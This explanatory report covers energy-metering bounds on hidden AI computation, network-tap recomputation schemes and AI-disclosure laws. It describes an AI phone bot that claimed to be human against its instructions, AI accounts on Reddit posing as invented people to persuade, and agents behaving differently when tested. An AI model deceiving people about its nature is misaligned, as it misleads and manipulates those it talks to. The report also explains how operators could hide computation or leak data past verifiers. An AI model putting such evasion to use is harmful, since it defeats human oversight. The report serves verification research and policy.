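Across all the combinations measured, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The energy needed for one operation at the high end of that range is therefore enough for almost 25 at the low end.

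Other measurements support the figures for data and voltage. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which an A100 multiplied matrices of the same size with either fixed or random values. With random values, it drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower, so each operation used about 74% more energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that random values make more bits flip.

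Lowering a chip's clock speed also lowers its voltage, as *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that reducing an A100's power limit from 250 to 150 watts cut inference energy by about a third, though the work took longer. The same work therefore used about 1.5 times as much energy at the higher limit. This matches the factor assumed for voltage, although the comparison includes all the energy the GPU used, not just the energy for arithmetic.

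### Two limits on hidden work

Hidden work needs both energy that the verifier can't distinguish from honest use and time when the machine is free. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, where capacity is the number of operations the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format during the observed period.

The energy limit follows in three steps:

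1. The verifier doesn't know how much energy each declared operation used. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it has to accept any total up to the highest plausible cost of the declared work, plus the highest plausible overhead. Overhead is the energy the machine uses for anything other than operations, such as leakage and cooling.
2. A cheating operator runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and keeps the overhead low. It can spend the energy it saves on hidden work.
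3. Dividing that energy by the lowest cost of a hidden operation gives the largest number of hidden operations the energy could pay for.

As a share of capacity, this is

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b,

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and b is the contribution from uncertain overhead.

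The declared work takes up at least a share h of the machine's time, so hidden work can use at most 1 − h. If its number format runs s times as fast as the declared one, then

time limit = (1 − h) × s.

Hidden work can't exceed either limit, so the smaller one is the bound.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine could do 1,000 operations in the declared format and the operator declares 500, so h = 0.5. Each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, each hidden one uses at least 0.5, and there is no uncertainty about overhead. The verifier has to accept a total of up to 600 units. If the operator does the declared work with 400, the remaining 200 are enough for 400 hidden operations, so the energy limit is 0.4. If the hidden format runs twice as fast, the time limit is 1.0. The smaller limit applies, so the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 40% of the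 machine's declared-format capacity.

The operator can also choose how much work to declare. Declaring more work lets it disguise more energy as declared use but leaves less free time for hidden computation. In this example, the bound is highest when the operator declares about 71% of capacity, where both limits equal 0.57. A verifier who wants a guarantee has to use this worst case.

### The results on an A100

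For the main calculation, the team assumed that the verifier could confirm that the declared work used a 16-bit number format. This narrowed the energy used per declared operation to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The hidden work used 8-bit whole numbers, which this chip can process at twice the top speed of 16-bit numbers.

To find the least energy hidden work could use per operation, the team ran the same declared job in a series of ten-second periods and added a different amount of hidden work each time. Each extra 8-bit operation added about 0.53 picojoules, and they used 0.51 to allow for measurement error. Dividing the total energy by the number of operations would have given a higher figure, because the total includes energy the GPU uses even when idle.

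The overhead also varied. The GPU drew 62.9 watts before any program had started using it and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. With an allowance for meter error, this left 41.2 watts of uncertainty.

With these values, the worst-case bound is 1.16, reached when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations run in a faster format.

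This bound is probably too high. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and that both number formats reach the manufacturer's published top speeds. On the team's programs, the 8-bit format was only 1.25 times as fast as the 16-bit one, which would reduce the bound to 0.91.

The team therefore also tested how much work they could hide. An honest run multiplied matrices filled with data that took a lot of energy to process, then idled until ten seconds had passed. A cheating run did the same number of declared multiplications with data that took less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. A cheating run passed if its total energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average for honest runs. The largest amount of hidden work that passed was 41% of the machine's capacity, with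 21.6% of capacity declared. The calculated bound at that level of declared work is 72%.

The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 if the verifier knows only the total energy and the declared number format. Even 0.41 is far too high for the verifier to enforce a strict limit on computation.

### Conditions that lower the bound

The verifier can lower the bound by getting more information or by making assumptions about the hidden work. Each row in the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

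| Added condition | What the operator has to do | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the declared number format | Allow a check of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The verifier recomputes the declared work on its own chips, knowing the original clock speed and where the data were stored | Provide the code and data, and lock or reveal its clock speeds | 0.34 |
| Each hidden operation costs at least as much as in two language-model tests | Nothing, but the verifier has to justify this assumption | 0.071 |
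| The chip's overhead is that of a chip already in use | Nothing, if it is working throughout the period | 0.059 |

Recomputing the declared work reduces the uncertainty about its energy use, but some remains because the verifier's chips may differ slightly from the operator's. The team allowed 0.05 picojoules per operation for this difference, based partly on tests of three more A100s, whose results agreed within 2% to 3%. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between chips from different manufacturers, the bound would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

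Recomputation helps very little unless the verifier knows what clock speed the operator used. Otherwise the operator can still change the voltage, and the bound stays at about 1. The chip could sign a record of its clock speed, the data centre could lock the clocks, or an antenna might pick up the clock's radio emission, much as TickTock does with laptop microphones. The team considers none of these methods ready to use, so the bounds of 0.34 and below are not yet achievable.

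The condition on hidden operations makes the largest proportional difference. The value of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing useful. When the team instead ran part of a real language model on text, each 8-bit hidden operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare energy was enough for about a fifth as many operations. This test used a model that had already been trained, so it is better evidence about hidden inference than about hidden training. The team does not claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

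Another option is to assume that hidden training uses a 16-bit format, because the team doubts that anyone could train a leading model from scratch with 8-bit whole numbers. That assumption alone lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66. Combining it with recomputation at a known clock speed lowers the bound to 0.23.

### Larger data centres and newer chips

Even a bound of 0.059 would allow a lot of hidden work in a large data centre. In Gloria Z's example of 10,000 GPUs, hidden work at 5.9% of capacity would reach the proposed treaty limit in about 20 days.

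This calculation assumes that the result for one A100 applies to a whole data centre, which the team has not established. An operator with many chips can also choose where to run each job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives an example with two servers. The first can do either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that the first did 100 of A and the second did 100 of B, when the first did 200 of B and the second did 200 of A. It can then show results for the 200 operations it declared while hiding another 200. The verifier could respond by requiring the operator to assign its declared jobs efficiently.

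Newer chips may allow more hidden work because they support smaller number formats. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), a B200 performed 4-bit operations about twice as fast as 8-bit ones. If its 8-bit operations are twice as fast as its 16-bit ones, as on the A100, hidden 4-bit work could run four times as fast as declared 16-bit work. Assuming the A100's energy figures still apply, that would raise the worst-case bound from 1.16 to about 1.56.

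Smaller number formats may also use less energy per operation, which would further raise the bound on hidden computation. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) measured about 17 watts for 4-bit work and 46 watts for 8-bit work on another Blackwell chip. Whether hidden 4-bit work would be useful depends on the model the operator wants to train or run.

### Kind of work and amount of work

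These weak bounds are consistent with the high success rates of methods that recognise training from power or current. Those methods identify the kind of work from how the signal changes over time, while the energy bound uses only total energy to calculate the most work that could have been done.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses 30 features of the current that don't depend on signal strength. Their probe doesn't respond to steady current, so it can't measure a GPU's total energy use. Kimpson's monitor of declared work used the same kind of probe.

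If an agreement bans all training at a site, recognising training is enough to justify an inspection, but if it allows small training runs, the verifier also needs to know how large each run was. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding the rhythm of training can't measure a run's size.

Recognising training can still help the verifier estimate the most computation it could have involved. If the verifier knows how long the training lasted and how many chips were available, it can calculate how much they could have done at full speed. In ten days, 1,000 A100s can do at most about 2.7 × 10²³ 16-bit operations. If the agreed limit is higher than that, the verifier knows the training stayed within it. If the limit is 10²³, the verifier can't tell, because real training runs well below a chip's top speed and the verifier doesn't know by how much.

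Changes in power over time might also expose hidden work that total energy doesn't. In the ten-second test, the honest run was idle for part of the period while the cheating run kept computing. Their total energies were close enough to pass, but their power traces would probably have differed. A more careful operator might match the traces too, though limits on how quickly a real chip can change its power draw should make this harder.

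*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two ways to account for computation by counting hours of chip use instead of energy. In one, the verifier calculates how many hours the declared work would take if run efficiently, and asks the operator to explain any extra hours. If the declared work should take 800,000 chip-hours and the operator used 1 million, the operator has to explain the other 200,000. An honest operator with inefficient software would have trouble doing so.

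The other way is to match each hour's power pattern to the declared work, much as Kimpson's monitor does. This method doesn't penalise inefficient software, but an operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while producing the same pattern, then use the saved hours for hidden work.

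## Recording a data centre's traffic and recomputing samples

A power meter measures how much energy the chips used, but not what they did with it. A more direct check is to record all traffic into and out of the data centre, then repeat some of the computing to see whether the results match the record. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes such a system for an agreement between rival governments.

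The recording device is a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting the flow. On optical fibre, the tap can be a fused-glass splitter, which divides the light between two fibres and has no electronics where anyone could hide a function. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, already uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic for regulators.

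### One request, from the tap to the verdict

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract.

1. **Recording.** The contract enters through a tapped cable, and the summary leaves through it. The tap hashes all the traffic in small groups of packets. It doesn't distinguish a contract from a software update.
2. **Committing.** The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a fibre that also gives the operator a copy. The operator recomputes them to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. From then on, the operator can't change the data without breaking the match.
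3. **Keeping the data.** The operator stores the contract and the summary. It also writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which job.
4. **Choosing.** Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them through a one-way link to a sealed environment inside the data centre.
5. **Recomputing.** The operator supplies the matching data, the model and its settings. The environment contains at least three separate sets of computers. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set checks the data against the hash, runs the model on the contract again and compares the result with the recorded summary.
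6. **Releasing the verdict.** A result leaves the environment only if all the sets agree. If they find nothing wrong, the verifier may learn only which hashes passed.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the check. If the data match but the recomputed summary differs, the operator may have lied about the work, but a technical fault is also possible. If the computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves and both sides investigate.

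This arrangement is elaborate because neither government would trust the other's chips. Cankaya mentions an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, a change that would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Each side therefore makes the comparison on its own small, simple computer. A faster, untrusted machine can rerun the model because it receives the contract but not the recorded summary, so it doesn't have the result it would need to fake.

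Even when traffic is hashed, an operator can hide messages in it, for example by choosing port number 5000 or 5001 for a connection to signal one bit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a gateway designed to make this harder. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers that both sides contribute to. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information.

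The operator has reason to worry that the hashes could reveal its traffic to the verifier. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every possible token and find the one that matched. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

### How much a random sample can establish

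The arithmetic is the same as for test entries in an audit log. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1% of records false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Records checked | Chance of finding a false one if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
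| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so 300 checks are about as informative for a billion records as for a million. In a small collection, the chance of finding a false record is slightly higher, because the verifier doesn't check the same record twice. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate in *ReplayAudit* that if ten of 200 training steps are false, checking ten steps would find at least one false step 40.9% of the time. The simpler formula gives 40.1%.

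Random checks can miss a small share of falsified requests, and in a large fleet that share can still be a lot of work. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the requests were falsified, but 0.1% is 17 million requests a day. If an operator falsified only 1,000 requests a day, 10,000 daily checks would have a 0.06% chance of catching it on any given day and about a 19% chance over a year.

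The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record. If a check does so only half the time, and 1% of records are false, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one false record, instead of 95%.

The operator must not be able to predict the sample, or it could record honestly only what it expected the verifier to check. It also has to commit to its records before the sample is drawn. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the auditor waits until the operator has sealed its records, then takes a random number from a public service. Their prototype instead generated its own random numbers after the sealing.

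Xia and colleagues also tested whether it helps to concentrate on suspicious records. Their system audits fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and checks more of the steps with unusual reported values, such as a sudden change in the model's error. In two tests where the cheating altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, this cut auditing time by 49% and 67% compared with uniform random sampling. In a third test, where the cheater skipped updates, few of the skipped updates looked unusual and the audit took 38% longer. In all three tests, the researchers used their knowledge of the cheating to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

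### Getting the same answer twice

Recomputation can give a slightly different result even if the operator was honest. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer rounds to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and so does adding another 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and how they split them depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the GPU processes together.

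Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are usually predictable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same GPU model, software, number format, division of the model among chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The exception was some software for compressed models, which adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. Of the factors that must match, only the batch size normally changes during operation, so the operator would have to log one extra number for each pass through the model.

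The verifier can recompute samples without the same GPU, using an emulator Cankaya wrote that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs. Most tests of the emulator covered separate parts of Qwen 3 4B, a small language model, but one covered a full pass through the model. The emulator is not yet optimised for speed.

A real service may be harder to reproduce. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a longer list of things to record, including the order of requests and the state of the cache, where the software keeps earlier results for reuse. It says an exact match is not guaranteed even with all of these. If one honest record in 10,000 failed to match, a verifier who made 10,000 checks a day would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day. The two sides would need to know the usual causes of mismatches and agree on how to investigate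 them before the system could support an accusation.

Accepting near matches would reduce false alarms but let the operator hide data in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token under an earlier checking method that tolerates small differences. Across 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which every GPU is fully used and the operator controls all the answers.

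Exact recomputation has also worked for some training. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In a random audit of a 7-billion-parameter model, their system rejected a false report about the size of an update. To check one step, the system must restore an earlier saved state and replay every step since, so checking a sample of training steps takes more computation than checking a sample of separate chatbot requests. These tests involved fine-tuning a small set of added parameters, which is much easier to replay than training a leading model from scratch on thousands of GPUs.

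### Data rates, cost and readiness

The amount of data seems manageable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, for a total of 40 gigabytes a second. In a year, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the verifier would receive 200 petabytes of hashes. Disks for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Hashing 100 packets at a time would reduce the hashes to 2 petabytes.

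Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates traffic of about 600 gigabits a second for 200,000 GPUs, nearly the same rate per GPU. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the tap hardware would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the price of a $9.3 billion data centre. Both traffic estimates cover only answering customers' requests. It is still unknown what else crosses a real data centre's boundary and how much of it the operator could explain.

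| Part | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and devices that copy and timestamp traffic | On sale and in use |
| Gateway that hashes traffic and removes hidden signals | Software simulation at 39 megabits a second, about 1/8,000 of the rate for 100,000 GPUs; other teams have built parts of it in hardware |
| Exact recomputation of inference | Working emulator, tested on a small model |
| Random audits of fine-tuning | Working prototype |
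| Sealed environment with three sets of computers | Design only, though inspectors of nuclear warheads have simpler systems that release only a yes or no |
| Isolation of the building | Design only |

Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed environment. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. Cankaya cites a system that takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day, enough for a useful sample. Nobody has yet combined such proofs with exact emulation of a GPU's rounding.

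### Work that never crosses a tap

The main objection to this approach is that a tap records only what passes through it. Some of Google's clusters connect more than 9,000 AI chips, and Cankaya accepts that a leading model's entire training run could take place inside one without sending data through a tap on the cluster's external links. Taps on the optical cables between chips would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's price, and they could record only random samples because there is so much data. Copper cables, which often connect chips within a rack, can't be split the way fibre can. Tapping them would require help from the manufacturers and at least a year of preparation.

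A simpler option is to limit the speed of the connections between groups of chips, because large training runs exchange far more data than inference does. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which these limits affected training and inference differently, and mentions a working prototype by the engineering company Amodo.

Taps at the boundary are meant to make the results of hidden work hard to get out, not to prevent the work itself, so data must have no other way out of the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the possible routes. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through 15 centimetres of concrete. In another, sound carried 17 million bits a second through about six centimetres of steel. Power cables, cooling water and hidden fibres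 could also carry data, or somebody could walk out with a disk.

The proposed defence combines metal enclosures, filters on the power cables, jamming, and sensors that detect signals. Guards and cameras would control access, and inspectors would dismantle some machines without warning. MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and dismantling ten racks could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the full defence. Cankaya wrote this survey, the system overview and the tap estimates, so they don't independently support each other.

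The aim is to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second. At five kilobits a second, secretly sending out a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years, but the same channel could carry about 54 megabytes of text a day, or roughly nine million words. The limit would therefore stop an operator from removing a secretly trained model, but not from receiving reports written by a hidden model inside. Instructions for that model could arrive in ordinary-looking prompts, because the Oxford gateway doesn't restrict hidden messages in incoming traffic.

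The verifier therefore also has to account for the machines' capacity. Recomputing samples helps establish how much chip time the declared work needed, and the verifier can compare the total with the time available. Timed memory challenges could help show that idle chips are empty. A busy data centre is easier to verify than a half-idle one because it has less spare chip time for hidden work, provided that the operator can't do the declared work faster than the verifier thinks. None of these measures would reveal an undeclared second data centre.

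### What the operator has to disclose

A meter on the main power supply reveals nothing directly about the operator's code or customers, but it sets only a loose limit on hidden work. Tightening that limit requires recomputing declared jobs. For Kimpson's probe, inspectors need temporary access to the operator's code, but not to customers' data.

Traffic recording requires the operator to keep every request and answer, along with the models and settings that produced them, for as long as the agreement specifies. The operator must hand over any of these that the verifier selects at random, but only to the sealed environment. If that environment works, the verifier can learn whether a job broke the rules without seeing the job. A failure could expose a company's models and its customers' messages. A deliberate fault can also leak one bit of information, so the two sides would have to agree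 on how many faults to tolerate.

Keeping every request also conflicts with promises like Apple's to delete each one after answering it. An operator with that policy would have no data to show when the verifier challenged a hash. Similarly, if the encryption keys exist only inside a trusted execution environment that the operator can't open, the tap records encrypted data that neither side can check.

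## Laws that make AI systems say they are not human

Someone who answers the phone can't record a data centre's traffic or recompute what its chips did to find out whether the caller is an AI. Several governments therefore require the companies that make or use AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with one. The broadest of these requirements is Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. American states have passed narrower ones, starting with California in 2018.

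### What Article 50(1) requires

Article 50(1) requires an AI system's provider to design the system so that people who interact with it directly learn they are dealing with AI by the start of their first interaction. A shop has this duty if it builds its own phone agent, but not if it buys a ready-made one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published in July, set out four conditions. The duty applies only if all of them hold:

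1. The system is an AI system, which rules out a traditional out-of-office reply.
2. Its provider intends it to interact, meaning that information or actions pass in both directions.
3. The interaction is direct, so the AI itself communicates with the person.
4. The other party is a human being and not another piece of software.

A system that works only in the background does not meet at least one of these conditions, so Article 50(1) does not require anyone to disclose it. The Commission's examples include spam filters, recommender systems and software that transcribes customers' calls to analyse their behaviour. Article 50(1) would therefore not require anyone to tell a customer that AI is processing their call with a human employee. Other rules might require disclosure, including Article 50(3), which covers emotion recognition. An agent that reads a company's files is also outside the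 Article 50(1) duty as long as it never interacts with a person.

The third condition also excludes text that an AI system drafts and a human properly reviews and sends. A human merely being able to step in is not enough. The recipient can't tell whether the human read the draft or just clicked a button.

AI agents are covered if they can interact with people while doing tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts. According to the Commission, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A provider often can't predict whether an agent will interact with a person, since the reply to an email may come from a person or another agent. In that case, the provider should build the agent to disclose itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

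The Act does not prescribe a wording. For phone calls, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone, a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, or the word "assistant" is not enough by itself. One prominent notice usually suffices, but AI companions, financial advice and conversations with children probably need reminders. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks.

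### Exceptions, fines and dates

Providers don't have to give notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A code-review chatbot sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public and a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal do not. A particular chatbot doesn't count as obvious just because most people know chatbots exist.

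A second exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. The Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example. Public authorities other than the police can also use the exception if the law authorises them and protects other people's rights. The exception does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes complaints must identify itself as AI.

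National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions. Anyone may complain to an authority. Fines for breaking any part of Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

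Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes and some published text. Generative systems already on the market before August 2, 2026, had until December 2 of that year to add the marks. The requirement to tell people that they are talking to AI applied to older systems from August 2. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

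### What triggers the American laws

The American state laws in this group are all narrower than Article 50(1). They differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose.

California's bot law took effect on July 1, 2019, according to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot*. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive that person about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. A prosecutor has to prove what the operator intended, which is much harder than proving that a notice was missing.

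The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) requires a business to give clear notice if its chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to believe that they are dealing with a human, regardless of the business's intent. The law covers speech as well as text, but only in trade and commerce, and has applied since September 2025.

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business to disclose that it is using AI in a consumer transaction if the customer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked, but only in high-risk interactions, such as those that collect health data or give legal advice. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that the state's first version was stricter, requiring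 licensed occupations to disclose AI at the start of any consumer interaction. A business is now safe from enforcement under the disclosure rules if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the interaction and throughout.

The newest laws concern companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a relationship with the user. California's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. It doesn't cover bots used only for customer service, or most smart speakers. New York's simpler rule, in the State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while it continues.

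*Chatbot Laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states with broadly similar laws by June 2026. The laws differ in how often they require reminders. Five states require them every three hours for everybody, while California and three others require them only for minors (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*). Connecticut and Washington require them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026. Washington's and Oregon's take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). California's governor has also signed bills to protect children online, which include limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reported in September in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

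California also came close to a general duty with AB 410, a bill that would have required any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human to identify itself at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked, whatever its purpose. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410*, the bill would also have added a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation, because the 2019 law has no express enforcement mechanism. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back on August 29, and LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists no later action.

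### One phone call under six laws

Suppose a furniture shop's AI agent phones a customer to offer an extended warranty. Its voice sounds human, it never says it is an AI, and the customer never asks.

| Law | In force since | Must the agent disclose itself? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | August 2, 2026 | Yes, at the start of the call | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California, bot law | July 1, 2019 | Probably not | None in the law itself |
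| Maine | September 2025 | Yes | Those of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Utah, current version | May 7, 2025 | No | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | No | Private lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, AI companions | November 5, 2025 | No | Up to $15,000 a day |

California's bot law probably doesn't apply because it covers only bots that communicate online, meaning on websites or applications. A call through an app might count. Even then, an honest description of the warranty might not break the law, because the operator breaks it only if they intend to deceive the customer about the content of the message. A separate California rule for automatic dialling machines requires a natural voice to speak first and tell the person if the recorded message uses an artificial voice. It is unclear whether an agent that composes its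 replies during the call counts as playing a recorded message.

In Utah, the agent would have to say it is an AI if the customer asked. If a licensed professional used it to give personal medical advice, it would have to say so aloud at the start. The two companion-chatbot laws don't apply because the agent sells warranties and forms no relationship. The penalties and start dates for New York and Maine come partly from Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, which warns companies that even a customer-service bot may fall under some state's rules.

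### How anyone would discover the breach

The customer in this example has a right to complain in the EU but no reason to use it, because an AI call without the notice sounds exactly like a call from a human. Most disclosure laws share this weakness, since the people they protect are the least likely to know that someone has broken the law.

The easiest test is to ask the caller. If it says it is an AI, that is good evidence, because a human salesperson has little reason to say so. A denial is much weaker evidence. In 2024, WIRED reporters tested a phone bot from Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. According to the California committee, the bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but the reporters easily got it to claim to be human. It also assured them that the patient "won't even know she's talking to an AI agent". Instructing a system to be honest therefore does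 not guarantee that it will be, so a regulator has to test what the system does.

Article 50(1) helps because it imposes a duty about design, so an authority doesn't have to catch a violation on a real customer's call. It can obtain the furniture shop's phone agent and run test calls, asking directly whether it is an AI in some but not others. If 300 random calls all begin with a notice, that would suggest the agent omits it less than about 1% of the time. This estimate doesn't hold if the shop can switch the notice off, or if the agent behaves differently when it recognises the authority's number.

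Business records are another clue. If the shop made 20,000 calls last month and employs two telephone salespeople, each would have had to make more than 450 calls every working day. A bill from a voice-AI supplier would probably explain how the shop made so many calls. However, these records would only show that AI made the calls. To prove that the AI failed to identify itself, the authority would need witnesses or recordings, and recordings raise further legal questions.

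There has been little visible enforcement. Article 50(1) has applied for only four months, and California's bot law has produced no well-known penalty in more than seven years. This could mean either that operators comply or that nobody notices when they don't.

### How well people and software recognise AI

People are bad at recognising AI in text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had volunteers chat for five minutes with a human and a model at the same time, then decide which was which. The volunteers chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. Guessing would have given 50%, so they did worse than chance against the model with a persona. The operator decides what instructions a model gets, and so has a large influence on whether people can recognise it. GPT-4.5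 is now an old model, and there is no reason to expect newer ones to be easier to spot.

The California committee cites a 2024 study with about 1,000 participants, most of whom could not tell human social media posts from those of a bot. Synthetic voices are also getting harder to tell from human ones. The committee describes a demonstration by the company Sesame in which a synthetic voice imitated breaths and chuckles and sometimes stumbled over a word and corrected itself, so listeners can't rely on such imperfections to identify a human.

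Platforms can see more than a single conversation, including when an account was created, where it connects from and how often it posts. Meta took action against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and estimated that about 3% of accounts were fake at any time. But researchers the committee cites easily created AI-driven accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. Estimates of the share of bots on Twitter in 2022 ranged from 25% to 68%, which suggests that they relied on different definitions of a bot or different ways of finding one.

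Even a good detector's flag would be weak evidence that a particular account is a bot. Suppose 3% of accounts are bots, and the detector flags 95% of the bots but also 5% of the humans. Only 37% of the flagged accounts would be bots. A platform can ask those accounts for further proof that they are human, but a regulator could not fine somebody on such evidence.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

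The best-known test of undisclosed AI in real arguments took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, and the people who replied to the accounts had not agreed to take part in a study.

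The experiment compared several ways of writing replies. One gave the model only the post. Another used a second model to infer the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, then tailored the argument to that person. Some accounts used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers measured success by "deltas", marks that posters award to replies that changed their view. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

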